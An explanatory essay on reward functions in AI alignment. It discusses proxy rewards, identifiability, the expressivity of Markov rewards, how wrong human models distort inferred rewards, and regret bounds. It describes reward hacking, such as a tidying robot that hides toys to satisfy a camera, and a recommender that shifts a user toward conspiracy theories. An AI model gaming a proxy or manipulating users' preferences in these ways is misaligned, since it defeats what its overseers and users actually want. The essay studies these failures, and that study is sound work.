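# Is It Worth Searching for an Agent's True Reward Function?

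## The question and the ideas it rests on

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each state, action or outcome. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, designers train an agent, such as a robot, a chess program or a language model, to make the total of these numbers as large as it can. Designers use the reward function to express what they want in a form a learning algorithm can use. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, disagree about how exact the reward function has to be. Some plans for safe AI depend on finding one that states precisely what people want. Critics reply that such a function, if it exists, is so hard to find, and a slightly wrong one so harmful, that searching for it could leave people worse off than not searching. Others think nobody needs the exact function.

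### A robot that tidies

Suppose a household robot's owners reward it for visible tidiness. A camera checks the living-room floor once an hour, and the robot gets 1 point if no stray object is in view and 0 otherwise. The arrangement of the room at a given moment is a *state*. Picking up a cup or pushing a toy under the sofa is an *action*. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and it can give either a single action or a probability for each of several actions. Researchers usually describe such a setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, the reward function and a *discount factor*.

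The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If the robot gets reward r₀ at the first check, r₁ at the next and so on, its *return* is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

With γ = 0.9, a point earned ten hours from now counts for about 0.35 of a point earned now, and the sum stays finite even if the robot never stops working. When outcomes depend on chance, researchers compare policies by value, which is the expected return from following a policy.

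Suppose the robot has two policies. It can carry every toy to its proper place, in which case the camera first finds a clear floor at the fourth check (t = 3). Or it can push all the toys under the sofa, so that the floor is clear by the second check (t = 1). Putting the toys away earns 0.9³/(1 − 0.9) = 7.29 points, while hiding them earns 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. A robot that maximises its return will therefore hide the toys.

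The owners wanted to find their things again. Suppose a reward of one point for every hour in which each object is in its proper place captures everything they care about. Under this reward, the robot that puts things away still earns 7.29, and the robot that hides them earns nothing. *Regret* is the true return lost by following a given policy instead of the best one, so if no policy does better than putting things away, hiding them has a regret of 7.29.

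### True reward and proxy reward

The *true reward function*, if there is one, is the reward function that would exactly express what the designer wants, or what humanity wants when the agent is powerful enough for that to matter. In the example, it is the rule about proper places. The camera's rule is a *proxy reward*, the reward function used in place of the true one. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. It is a case of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

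Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a formal test. A true reward and a proxy form a hackable pair if switching from some policy to another would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. Their example is also a cleaning robot, in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the owners reward the robot only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy never reverses the order of two cleaning plans, although it ties some that differ in true reward. If they reward it only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the other two rooms gets a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

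Rounding can also be harmless or harmful. A proxy of 1 point per room works when the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy fails, because the robot still scores higher for cleaning the attic and the bedroom (truly worth 2.5) than for cleaning only the kitchen (truly worth 3).

A proxy can be slightly wrong in more than one sense. A *perturbation* is a change to a reward function that is small by some stated measure. If the camera misjudged every scene a little, with an error below some fixed size ε in every state, that would be a *uniform error*. The camera in the living room instead has a *localised error*, which is large in a few states and absent elsewhere, so its average is small. The camera agrees with the true reward whenever objects lie on the floor or in their places, and is wrong only when they are out of sight. The small average doesn't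 protect the owners if the robot can reach those few states at any time and stay there.

Whether it reaches them depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how widely an agent searches for high-scoring behaviour. A robot that tries only small variations on the way its owners tidy up may never discover the sofa, but one that tries every possible sequence of actions will.

### Three ways of searching

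Joar Skalse (2025), in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues for using a reward function rather than having the robot copy its owners. Skalse's reason is that reward maximisation is the only way to give an AI system a goal that is not tied to what people already know how to do. A chess program that imitates strong human players may become slightly better than they are by combining the best of their play. To invent new strategies and become far better than human players, it needs something like a reward for winning, together with a method of search or learning. Skalse expects the same to hold for language models once people want them to do more than automate familiar work.

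The designers can write the reward function by hand, as the robot's owners did with the camera. This gives them a rule they can read and check, but it covers only what they thought to include.

They can also infer it from behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes what people do and infers which reward function would explain it. Recordings of ordinary behaviour are plentiful and need no labels, which is a large part of the method's appeal for Skalse. But the algorithm needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's preferences lead to their actions. An owner who leaves cups on the table overnight may not mind them there, or may mind a good deal but be too tired to clear them. *Identifiability* is the question of how far the evidence narrows down the true reward function.

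Engineers can instead ask human annotators to compare two recordings of the robot at work and choose the better one. They train a neural network on many such choices to predict which of two recordings a person would pick, and derive a reward from its predictions. This network is called a *reward model*. Training an agent against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common last stage in making a chatbot.

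Designers also mix these methods. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent whose reward might come from the number of software tests passed, human annotations, a constitution (a written set of principles for the system to follow) or all of these together. The resulting reward is still a proxy for the true reward function. As Skalse points out, no data set contains that function, so every method rests on assumptions about how the data relate to it.

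Searching for an agent's true reward function is the most demanding version of what alignment researchers call *outer alignment*. The researcher Evan Hubinger defined this as the problem of finding a reward function such that a model that optimised it would be desirable. He defined *inner alignment* as the problem of training a model that actually optimises the reward function it was trained on.

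### The case against the search

The argument that the search may do more harm than good runs as follows.

1. A reward function that states exactly what people want may exist.
2. The candidates among which one would have to find it are very many.
3. Under strong optimisation, a reward function that is close to the true one but not equal to it leads to bad outcomes.
4. The search is costly, and it may well end at a near miss.
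5. So searching for the true reward function may do more harm than good.

Granting that the function exists is a concession. If it does not, the search has no target, and the conclusion arrives sooner.

Even a simple environment has an enormous number of possible reward functions. If we describe the living room by just 20 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the cup is on the table or the drawer is shut, it has 2²⁰ states, a little over a million. If each state's reward can only be good or bad, the number of possible reward functions is 2 to the power of 1,048,576, which has more than 315,000 digits. This number alone proves little, because many of these functions would lead to the same behaviour, a learner can apply what it knows about one state to similar states, and a large part of the space might be good enough. The size is alarming only if near misses are bad, because then almost none of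 the space is acceptable.

Searching for the true reward function can be wasteful, because it takes effort that could go to other things. It can also be harmful because of what people do with the result. Owners who know that their reward function is crude will keep the robot weak or watch it closely. After years of work, however, they may believe they have nearly got the function right and let a far more capable robot maximise it. The remaining error would then harm them more than the crude version ever did. The argument thus compares the search with some alternative, such as a weaker agent or one that imitates people, and its strength depends on how good that alternative would be.

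### The case for an approximation

The opposing argument takes the same form.

1. Reward errors differ in what they cost, and errors of the right kind cost little.
2. Designers can limit how hard and how widely an agent optimises a reward function.
3. Training can produce an agent that behaves well even if the reward used in training does not state exactly what people want.
4. So an approximate reward function can be enough, at least if it is wrong in the right places or if designers use it in the right way.

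Unlike the premises of the first argument, these do not depend on each other, so a critic has to answer each one. Even if most errors in learned reward functions are the kind that can do serious harm, limiting optimisation might still prevent that harm. And if those limits reduced performance too much, trained agents might still never adopt the reward function as their goal.

Neither side recommends searching for the exact function, but they disagree about what partial success is worth. If near misses are ruinous, a reward model with half the errors of its predecessor may be no safer when a very capable agent uses it, and may be more dangerous because people trust it more. If losses shrink as errors shrink, each improvement helps somewhat, and it makes sense to keep searching for a better function even with no hope of finding the true one. "Is the search worth it?" can therefore refer to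 the search for the exact function or for a closer approximation, and a person can consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

### Who has argued what

The claim about near misses comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment. He argued that a future missing a single essential part of human values could lose nearly all its worth, a thesis called *value fragility*. Marklund and colleagues formalize the worry about the size of the space with a lower bound on the information that a safe reward function must carry. They add that a designer can usually patch any one failure after finding it, but that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. They also argue that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can get valuable results from an imperfect proxy, which is a premise for the other side.

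John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, has argued that a proxy close to the true reward everywhere is safe to maximise, and that the trouble comes from proxies that are accurate in familiar situations but fail outside them. Katja Grace (2019), in *But exactly how complex and fragile*, doubts that the usual illustrations of fragility are representative. In these, a person writes down a list of values and leaves out a whole component, such as consciousness. Grace expects that a system that learned values from examples would make milder mistakes. She also thinks people could correct mistakes over time, provided AI systems do not take control abruptly.

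Paul Christiano (2017) also makes correction central in *Corrigibility*. He calls an agent corrigible if it helps its overseers notice and repair its errors and stay in control. He argues that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseers' preferences can already tell that they would want it to understand those preferences better. On his view, designers need to reach only a "broad basin" of acceptable agents, within which errors tend to shrink, rather than an exact point. A later reply, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes this claim.

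In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Alex Turner rejects the search more firmly than anyone else named so far. He calls its goal *robust grading*, meaning an objective that stays correct however hard a capable agent optimises it. He thinks producing such an objective may be harder than the whole alignment problem, and he regards any plan that relies on it as doomed. But he does not accept that alignment therefore fails. In his view, reward is a tool for shaping what a model learns, and it need not resemble what the model learns.

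## Whether an exact reward function exists and can be identified

A search for the true reward function can fail however much effort goes into it. There may be no reward function that expresses what people want. Even if there is one, the evidence people can collect may fit many other functions just as well.

### Tasks that no reward function can express

Much of reinforcement learning rests on Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, the idea that every goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this idea for *Markov* reward functions, the standard kind in reinforcement learning. These can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state.

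Abel and colleagues imagine a designer who first decides on a task and then looks for a reward function that expresses it. The designer might define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that there are tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

One of their examples needs only two states and two actions, and the task is to take each action in exactly one state. Suppose the household robot alternates between the living room and the kitchen every hour, starting in the living room, and can vacuum or mop in each. The owners want to try out both machines, so they will accept vacuuming in the living room and mopping in the kitchen, or the reverse, but not the same machine in both rooms.

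Write V₁ and M₁ for the rewards for vacuuming and mopping the living room, and V₂ and M₂ for the kitchen. Leaving out a factor that all four plans share, their returns are:

| Living room | Kitchen | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| vacuum | mop | V₁ + γM₂ | yes |
| mop | vacuum | M₁ + γV₂ | yes |
| vacuum | vacuum | V₁ + γV₂ | no |
| mop | mop | M₁ + γM₂ | no |

The returns of the two acceptable plans add up to V₁ + M₁ + γ(V₂ + M₂), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable plans, so no choice of numbers can rank both acceptable plans above both unacceptable ones.

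The owners can solve this by giving the robot a memory. If the state also records which machine was used last, they can give the robot one point each time it switches, and each machine will then stay in one room. But memory makes the reward function much larger. The living room described earlier has about a million states, so a function that also depends on the previous state needs a value for each of about a trillion pairs. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that functions of an agent's entire history are reasonable to learn.

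Abel and colleagues also tested how often a suitable reward function exists. They tried many settings of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and computed whether any reward function made exactly the policies in each set optimal. In nearly every setting, some sets had no such reward function, and this was more common when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. More sets had a suitable reward function when Abel and colleagues required only that every acceptable policy be nearly optimal and better than every unacceptable one.

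The same paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function whenever one exists and reports when none does. However, the algorithm needs to know the environment, and some tasks have a suitable reward function in each of several environments, such as different houses, but no single function that works in all of them.

### When a reward function must exist

These results start from what a designer thinks of policies. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences about what happens. They suppose that a person compares lotteries over histories, where a history is the full sequence of observations and actions and a lottery gives each history a probability. A Markov reward function that represents these preferences exists if and only if five conditions hold:

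1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity*: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. *Independence*: a person who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
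5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: an event that comes first can shrink the person's preference between two continuations, but cannot reverse it.

The first four are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used to found expected utility theory. They guarantee a utility function u over whole histories, and one could define the reward at each step as the utility that the step adds. That reward would depend on everything that came before, however. The fifth condition removes the dependence. For an event t and two continuations A and B, it requires

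u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the discount factor for that event. The owners with two machines violate this condition. After the robot vacuums the living room they prefer that it mop the kitchen, and after it mops the living room they prefer that it vacuum the kitchen. Multiplying by a number that is never negative cannot turn one preference into its opposite.

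Anyone who doubts that the true reward function exists must therefore reject at least one of the five conditions, or the way Bowling and colleagues set up the problem. Some ordinary goals break the conditions. For example, a taxi company may want the fastest service possible with an accident risk below a fixed limit. It prefers a slow, safe route to a fast one that exceeds the limit. If it mixes each route with a third, extremely safe one, both mixtures may fall within the limit, and the company will prefer the mixture with the fast route. This reversal violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such limits can also violate continuity.

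Goals about risk can fail in another way, because the best choice may depend on the past. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by luck, then chooses 0 or 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The agent should choose the opposite of what it received. A reward function can express this goal if the state includes the first number. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions for when a Markov reward function can express risk-sensitive tasks, tasks with several objectives, and modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

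A better memory does not fix a failure of completeness, which occurs when someone's values don't settle how two options compare. As Bowling and colleagues point out, being equally happy with an apple or a banana differs from having no preference at all, and philosophers have argued that virtues such as justice and mercy cannot be compared. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so a reward function would add a judgment that the person never made.

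### Whether people have one stable reward function

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people routinely construct preferences from reasons and values when a decision calls for them. An owner who is asked whether the robot should save an hour's work or a child's drawing has to think about what the drawing means, and may answer differently next week or in front of the child. A table of preferences records the answer but not the concepts behind it. The paper concludes that reward learning suits only narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

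"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that a general assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant rather than a person's preferences, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. The paper is presented as a critical review, not a decisive argument for any one thesis. Its case is strongest against a single reward function for everything a person cares about, and has little force against a reward function for a narrow task such as sorting cups.

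Preferences also change, and an AI system can change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this by adding the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the Markov decision process. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can move the person from one state to another.

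In their main example, Carroll and colleagues describe a system that can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first never wants to see them, and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who always wants to see them and rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best policy over any period longer than two steps is to convert him. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks have a very similar objective.

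Designers could instead have the system keep optimising Bob's initial reward function. This protects him if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep feeding him conspiracy theories and prevent him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found flaws in all of them. Some reward the system for influencing people in ways they may not want, and others are so cautious that in many settings the only optimal behaviour is to do nothing.

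The difficulty is deciding which of Bob's evaluations should count, and recording his cognitive state more accurately would not solve it. The mathematics does not settle this either, because the same numbers could describe, for example, a system that gets Bob to enjoy exercise, and that influence might look like a kindness.

A defender of the true reward function can answer that it is a useful idealisation. Bowling and colleagues supply part of this defence by pointing out that people's goals are distinct from the behaviour they use to pursue them, so evidence that people choose irrationally does not show that they lack coherent goals. They do assume, however, that people can express their goals rationally. Changing preferences can also be represented mathematically, because designers can always choose a single function that scores whole trajectories, including any changes in preferences.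 Carroll and colleagues define their eight objectives this way.

The idealisation that a true reward function exists is good enough for many purposes. To define regret, for example, a researcher only needs to suppose some true reward function, and can then repeat the calculation for other candidates. If a proxy does well under all the plausible candidates, nobody has to decide which one is real. The idealisation is less useful for a plan that depends on finding the exact function, because where the candidates disagree, somebody has to choose between them, and more evidence about what people currently want will not settle the choice.

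### Many reward functions, one best policy

From here on, we assume that a true reward function exists. Even then, different reward functions can lead to identical behaviour. The standard result comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards to help an agent learn faster, and asked which additions leave the best policy unchanged.

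Their answer uses a *potential function* Φ, which gives each state an arbitrary number. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its reward. Over a whole trajectory, each later state's contribution is added when the agent arrives and subtracted in the same amount when it leaves, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the order of the policies doesn't change.

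Take a room with two states, messy and tidy. In each state the robot can keep the room as it is or change it to the other state. The owners' true reward is 1 whenever the room ends up tidy, and γ = 0.9. Setting Φ(messy) = 0 and trying two values for Φ(tidy) gives two more reward functions:

| Move | True reward | With Φ(tidy) = 10 | With Φ(tidy) = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| messy to tidy | 1 | 10 | −8 |
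| messy to messy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tidy to tidy | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| tidy to messy | 0 | −10 | 10 |

With the rewards in the last column, the best policy is still to tidy the room and keep it tidy, even though the robot loses 8 points for tidying and gets 10 for making a mess. From a messy room, tidying and then keeping the room tidy earns −8 + 0.9 × 20 = 10, where 20 is the value of collecting 2 points every hour forever. Doing nothing in a messy room earns 0. Making a mess in a tidy room earns 10 points at once but loses the 20 that a tidy room is worth, and tidying it again loses another 8. Since Φ(tidy) can be any number, infinitely many reward functions share this best policy, and someone who only watches a perfect robot cannot tell which of them it is maximising.

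Shaping of this kind is harmless even if the owners move house, because it preserves the best policy whatever the transition probabilities are. But it can do harm if the discount factor changes. With γ = 0.5, the true reward still favours tidying. Under the function in the last column, however, keeping a tidy room tidy is worth 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, while making a mess gives an immediate reward of 10, so the robot will scatter the toys and leave them there.

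Another ambiguity becomes harmful when the environment changes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call it S′-redistribution in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For an agent that maximises expected return, only the average reward of an action over its possible results matters, so a designer can shift reward between those results without changing which actions are best, as long as the average stays the same.

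Suppose the robot can put a vase on a shelf, where it stays with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.1. A reward of 1 if the vase stays and 0 if it falls averages 0.9, and so does a reward of 0 if it stays and 9 if it falls. If leaving the vase on the floor is worth 0.7 under both functions, the robot uses the shelf under either one. In a house with a slippery shelf, where the vase falls half the time, the shelf is worth 0.5 under the first function, so the robot leaves the vase on the floor. Under the second function the shelf is worth 4.5, so the robot still uses it. The problem is worse for moves that are impossible in the original house. They never affect the average, so a learned function can assign them any reward.

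Skalse and colleagues use the term *partial identifiability* for cases in which several reward functions fit even unlimited data. By their test, this matters only if those functions give different results in the intended use. If the results are the same, the designers can pick any of them. Demonstrations from one house may thus be enough to run a robot in that house but not elsewhere. Combining demonstrations with other evidence, or watching the same person in several environments, can rule out more functions.

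On this account, a reward function can be identified more or less precisely, and a designer rarely needs the true function itself. But the demonstrator in these examples always acts optimally, unlike real people.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a learner trying to infer the reward function of a person whose degree of rationality is unknown. To make the learner's job as easy as possible, they assume it already knows what the person would do in every state. The learner then has to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases, habits and mistakes.

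Take again the owner who leaves cups on the table overnight, and suppose that this owner does put toys away. A sensible pair would combine a liking for tidy rooms with tiredness, but these pairs predict exactly the same behaviour:

- The owner wants nothing, so the reward is 0 everywhere, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The owner is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the owner does, including leaving the cups out.
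- The owner gets a reward of −1 for everything the owner does and always chooses the worst action available.

A robot that adopts the owner's supposed reward function would have no reason to do anything in the first case, would leave cups on tables in the second, and would work against the owner in the third. Any reward function fits the behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Watching the owner in more houses does not help, because each pair can predict the right behaviour there too. Without some assumption about planners, any policy the robot follows will have at least half the largest possible regret under some reward function the owner might have.

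Scientists who face many explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They argue that simplicity does not select the sensible pair:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a short program. Any pair that fits the behaviour therefore contains a full description of the policy, and cannot be much simpler than the policy.
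2. Short programs can also build each of the three absurd pairs out of the policy. Those pairs are thus hardly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest explanations available.
3. A short program can reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward function. So for every sensible pair there is one of about the same complexity in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards.
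4. The sensible pair has to include information that the policy lacks, namely which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. It is therefore probably more complex than the absurd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann offer the last step as a conjecture. They support it with evidence that people's judgements about rationality are intricate and vary between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. In one study they cite, irrelevant numbers influenced how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include such details. The earlier steps also depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, because somebody could design a language in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed pair remains, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's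 values from their negation.

People nevertheless routinely guess each other's wishes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and they hope that a learner given a few of them could work out the rest from data.

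The most common assumption about people in machine learning is that they are noisily rational. Under *Boltzmann rationality*, the probability that a person makes a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is its expected utility and β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. Suppose the owner puts the cups away on three nights out of four. The odds of 3 to 1 imply that β times the difference in utility is ln 3, or about 1.1. Because the odds only give us this product, we can't tell a careful owner with mild preferences from a careless owner with strong ones. But if we assume β is positive, which rules out the owner who plans backwards, we can infer that the owner prefers the cups put away.

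Assuming noisy rationality can also mislead. An owner who is too tired to put the cups away three nights in four would seem to prefer them on the table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to noisy rationality because people deviate from their best options in systematic ways that random noise does not describe. A list of known biases would help, but it might omit an important one.

Evidence about how a person thinks could narrow the choice further. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and believe her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and believe from his confident manner that he has a better hand. These goals are opposites, but they lead to the same action. We could tell which goal she had if we could inspect the procedure she follows and see whether she estimates her chances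 from the cards or from his behaviour. This would also require an assumption about what the steps of her procedure mean.

### How much a wrong model of the human matters

If reward inference always depends on a somewhat wrong model of the person, it matters how much errors in the model distort the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this.

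Hong and colleagues describe the reward function by a set of parameters θ, such as the value of reaching a goal. The learner assumes a model of how a person with given parameters would act, and picks the parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measure the error in this model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

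The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set, any assumed model and any margin, however small, there is a possible human who stays within that margin of the model in every state and for every reward function. This human's most likely actions are exactly those in the data, yet the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half the largest the parameter space allows.

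Their construction relies on a very narrow range of actions contributing almost nothing to the divergence. For example, suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward depends on one parameter. If the parameter is below 0.001, the person has a quirk that makes numbers in a tiny interval a billion times more likely than the model predicts. Observing a number from that interval is strong evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, but a learner who doesn't know about the quirk sees an ordinary number and may infer something completely different. The quirk only causes this error if it affects exactly the numbers that appear in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

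The encouraging result rests on two assumptions. One is that the data identify a unique set of true parameters. The other is that the true human policy and the assumed model are both *strongly log-concave* in the parameters. This means that, as the parameters vary, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c, so that it has a single peak. Roughly, an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under these assumptions,

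expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

where the average is over the states that the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, which reduces the bound on the distance itself by about 30%.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results when a person misjudges how the environment works. This bound grows linearly with the size of the misjudgement, but the growth can be steep, because the multiplier is 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)². With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, the multiplier is 1,000, and with γ = 0.99 it is 100,000. The actual divergence may be much smaller than the bound, but for long-term tasks the theorem alone guarantees a small divergence only when the misjudgement is tiny.

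Hong and colleagues' experiments are more reassuring. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person tried to reach a goal of unknown value while avoiding lava, and could settle for a nearer square worth 1 point. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated person either overestimated their control over the moves or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, the learner had to infer the pad's location from simulated players who misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning the game. In all these tests, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the reward error grew no faster than the divergence.

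In the test with human data, ten people played a version of Lunar Lander with simpler controls. They tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human policy. They then changed the learner's model of the player step by step from a near-perfect player towards this policy, and the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate.

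This is evidence that ordinary human mistakes are not adversarial, at least in a game where the unknown part of the reward is a single number. A reward function for everything a person values would have far more parameters, and real improvements to a model of human behaviour need not move it straight towards the truth. The theorem also does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it assumes that the data identify the true parameters. It bounds the error in the inferred reward when a designer's assumptions are nearly right, but it does not show how to find such assumptions. The bound also requires log-concavity, which can fail even in a simple navigation task that Hong and colleagues describe. They warn that anyone who relies on the bound when log-concavity fails could infer a disastrous reward function without noticing.

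Hong and colleagues bound the error in the parameters but not the loss from acting on them. They explain that some environments amplify small differences between a learned and a true reward function, so nobody can bound how badly an agent will perform without knowing where it will operate.

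## When a small reward error causes a large loss

A robot's owners care less about the error in a reward function than about the regret it causes. The same average error can cause almost no regret or almost the maximum possible, depending on where the error lies and which states the robot can reach.

### Errors that stay small everywhere

Suppose a proxy has a uniform error, so that in every state it is within ε of the true reward. The proxy return and the true return of any one policy can then differ by at most

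ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Write J(π) for the true return of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its proxy return. Let π* be the policy with the highest true return and π̂ the policy with the highest proxy return. The regret of π̂ is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The first and last brackets each compare the two returns of a single policy, so neither can exceed ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy has a higher proxy return than π̂. Therefore

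regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2, while the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The regret is therefore at most 2% of the largest possible return, whatever the discount factor.

A robot can lose this much. Suppose it can spend all its time in either of two rooms, whose true rewards are 0.52 and 0.50 per step. If the proxy undervalues the better room by 0.01 and overvalues the other by 0.01, both score 0.51. A robot that happens to choose the worse room loses 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. The errors must have opposite signs to cause this loss. A proxy that is 0.01 too high in every state does no harm, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount.

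This result supports the view that an approximation is enough, since halving the error halves the largest possible loss. But to use it, a designer has to know that the error is small in every state, including states nobody has looked at.

### One bad state in a million

Suppose an environment has a million states, and the proxy equals the true reward in all but one, where the true reward is 0 and the proxy gives 1. The highest reward in any other state is 0.9. The average error is one millionth, ten thousand times smaller than the error of 0.01 above.

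If the agent can quickly reach the bad state and stay there, it will. With γ = 0.99, staying in the best state that the proxy scores correctly earns 90 under both the proxy and the true reward. Staying in the bad state earns about 100 under the proxy but about 0 under the true reward, so the regret is about 90. The bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) still holds, but it is useless here because the largest error, ε, is 1. The bound therefore allows a regret of 200, which is more than the agent could lose.

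A better guide is to weight each error by how often the agent meets it. Write F(π, s) for the *visit count* of state s under policy π, meaning the expected number of visits, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. The visit counts of any policy add up to 1/(1 − γ), and its return is the sum over all states of reward times visit count. If r is the true reward and r̂ the proxy, the earlier derivation gives

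regret ≤ Σₛ F(π*, s) × [r(s) − r̂(s)] + Σₛ F(π̂, s) × [r̂(s) − r(s)]

The first sum measures how much the proxy undervalues what the best policy does, and the second measures how much it overvalues what the agent does. The best policy never enters the bad state, so the first sum is 0. The agent spends nearly all its time in that state, so the second is about 100. The other 999,999 states add nothing to either sum, no matter how accurate the proxy is there.

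The distance to the bad state also matters. Suppose it is k steps from the best honest state and the agent earns nothing on the way. The agent will go there if 100 × 0.99ᵏ is more than 90, which is true for up to ten steps. With γ = 0.999 it would travel up to 105 steps, so an error can mislead a more patient agent without affecting a less patient one. If the agent could spend only one step in the bad state, in place of one step in the honest state, it would lose at most 0.9.

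The direction of the error also matters. If the true reward in the odd state were 1 and the proxy gave 0, the agent would stay in the honest state and earn 90 instead of 100, a loss of 10. An error of the same size in the other direction loses 90. In their paper on reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues worry less about complex behaviour that is good but scores badly on the proxy, because an agent is unlikely to come across it, just as an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They do worry about simple good behaviour, which may appear early in training and lead designers to trust a proxy that later fails.

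The loss therefore depends more on where an error is and whether the agent can reach it than on the average size of the error.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues prove that an imperfect proxy and the true reward almost never form an unhackable pair, meaning one in which a change that increases the proxy reward never decreases the true reward.

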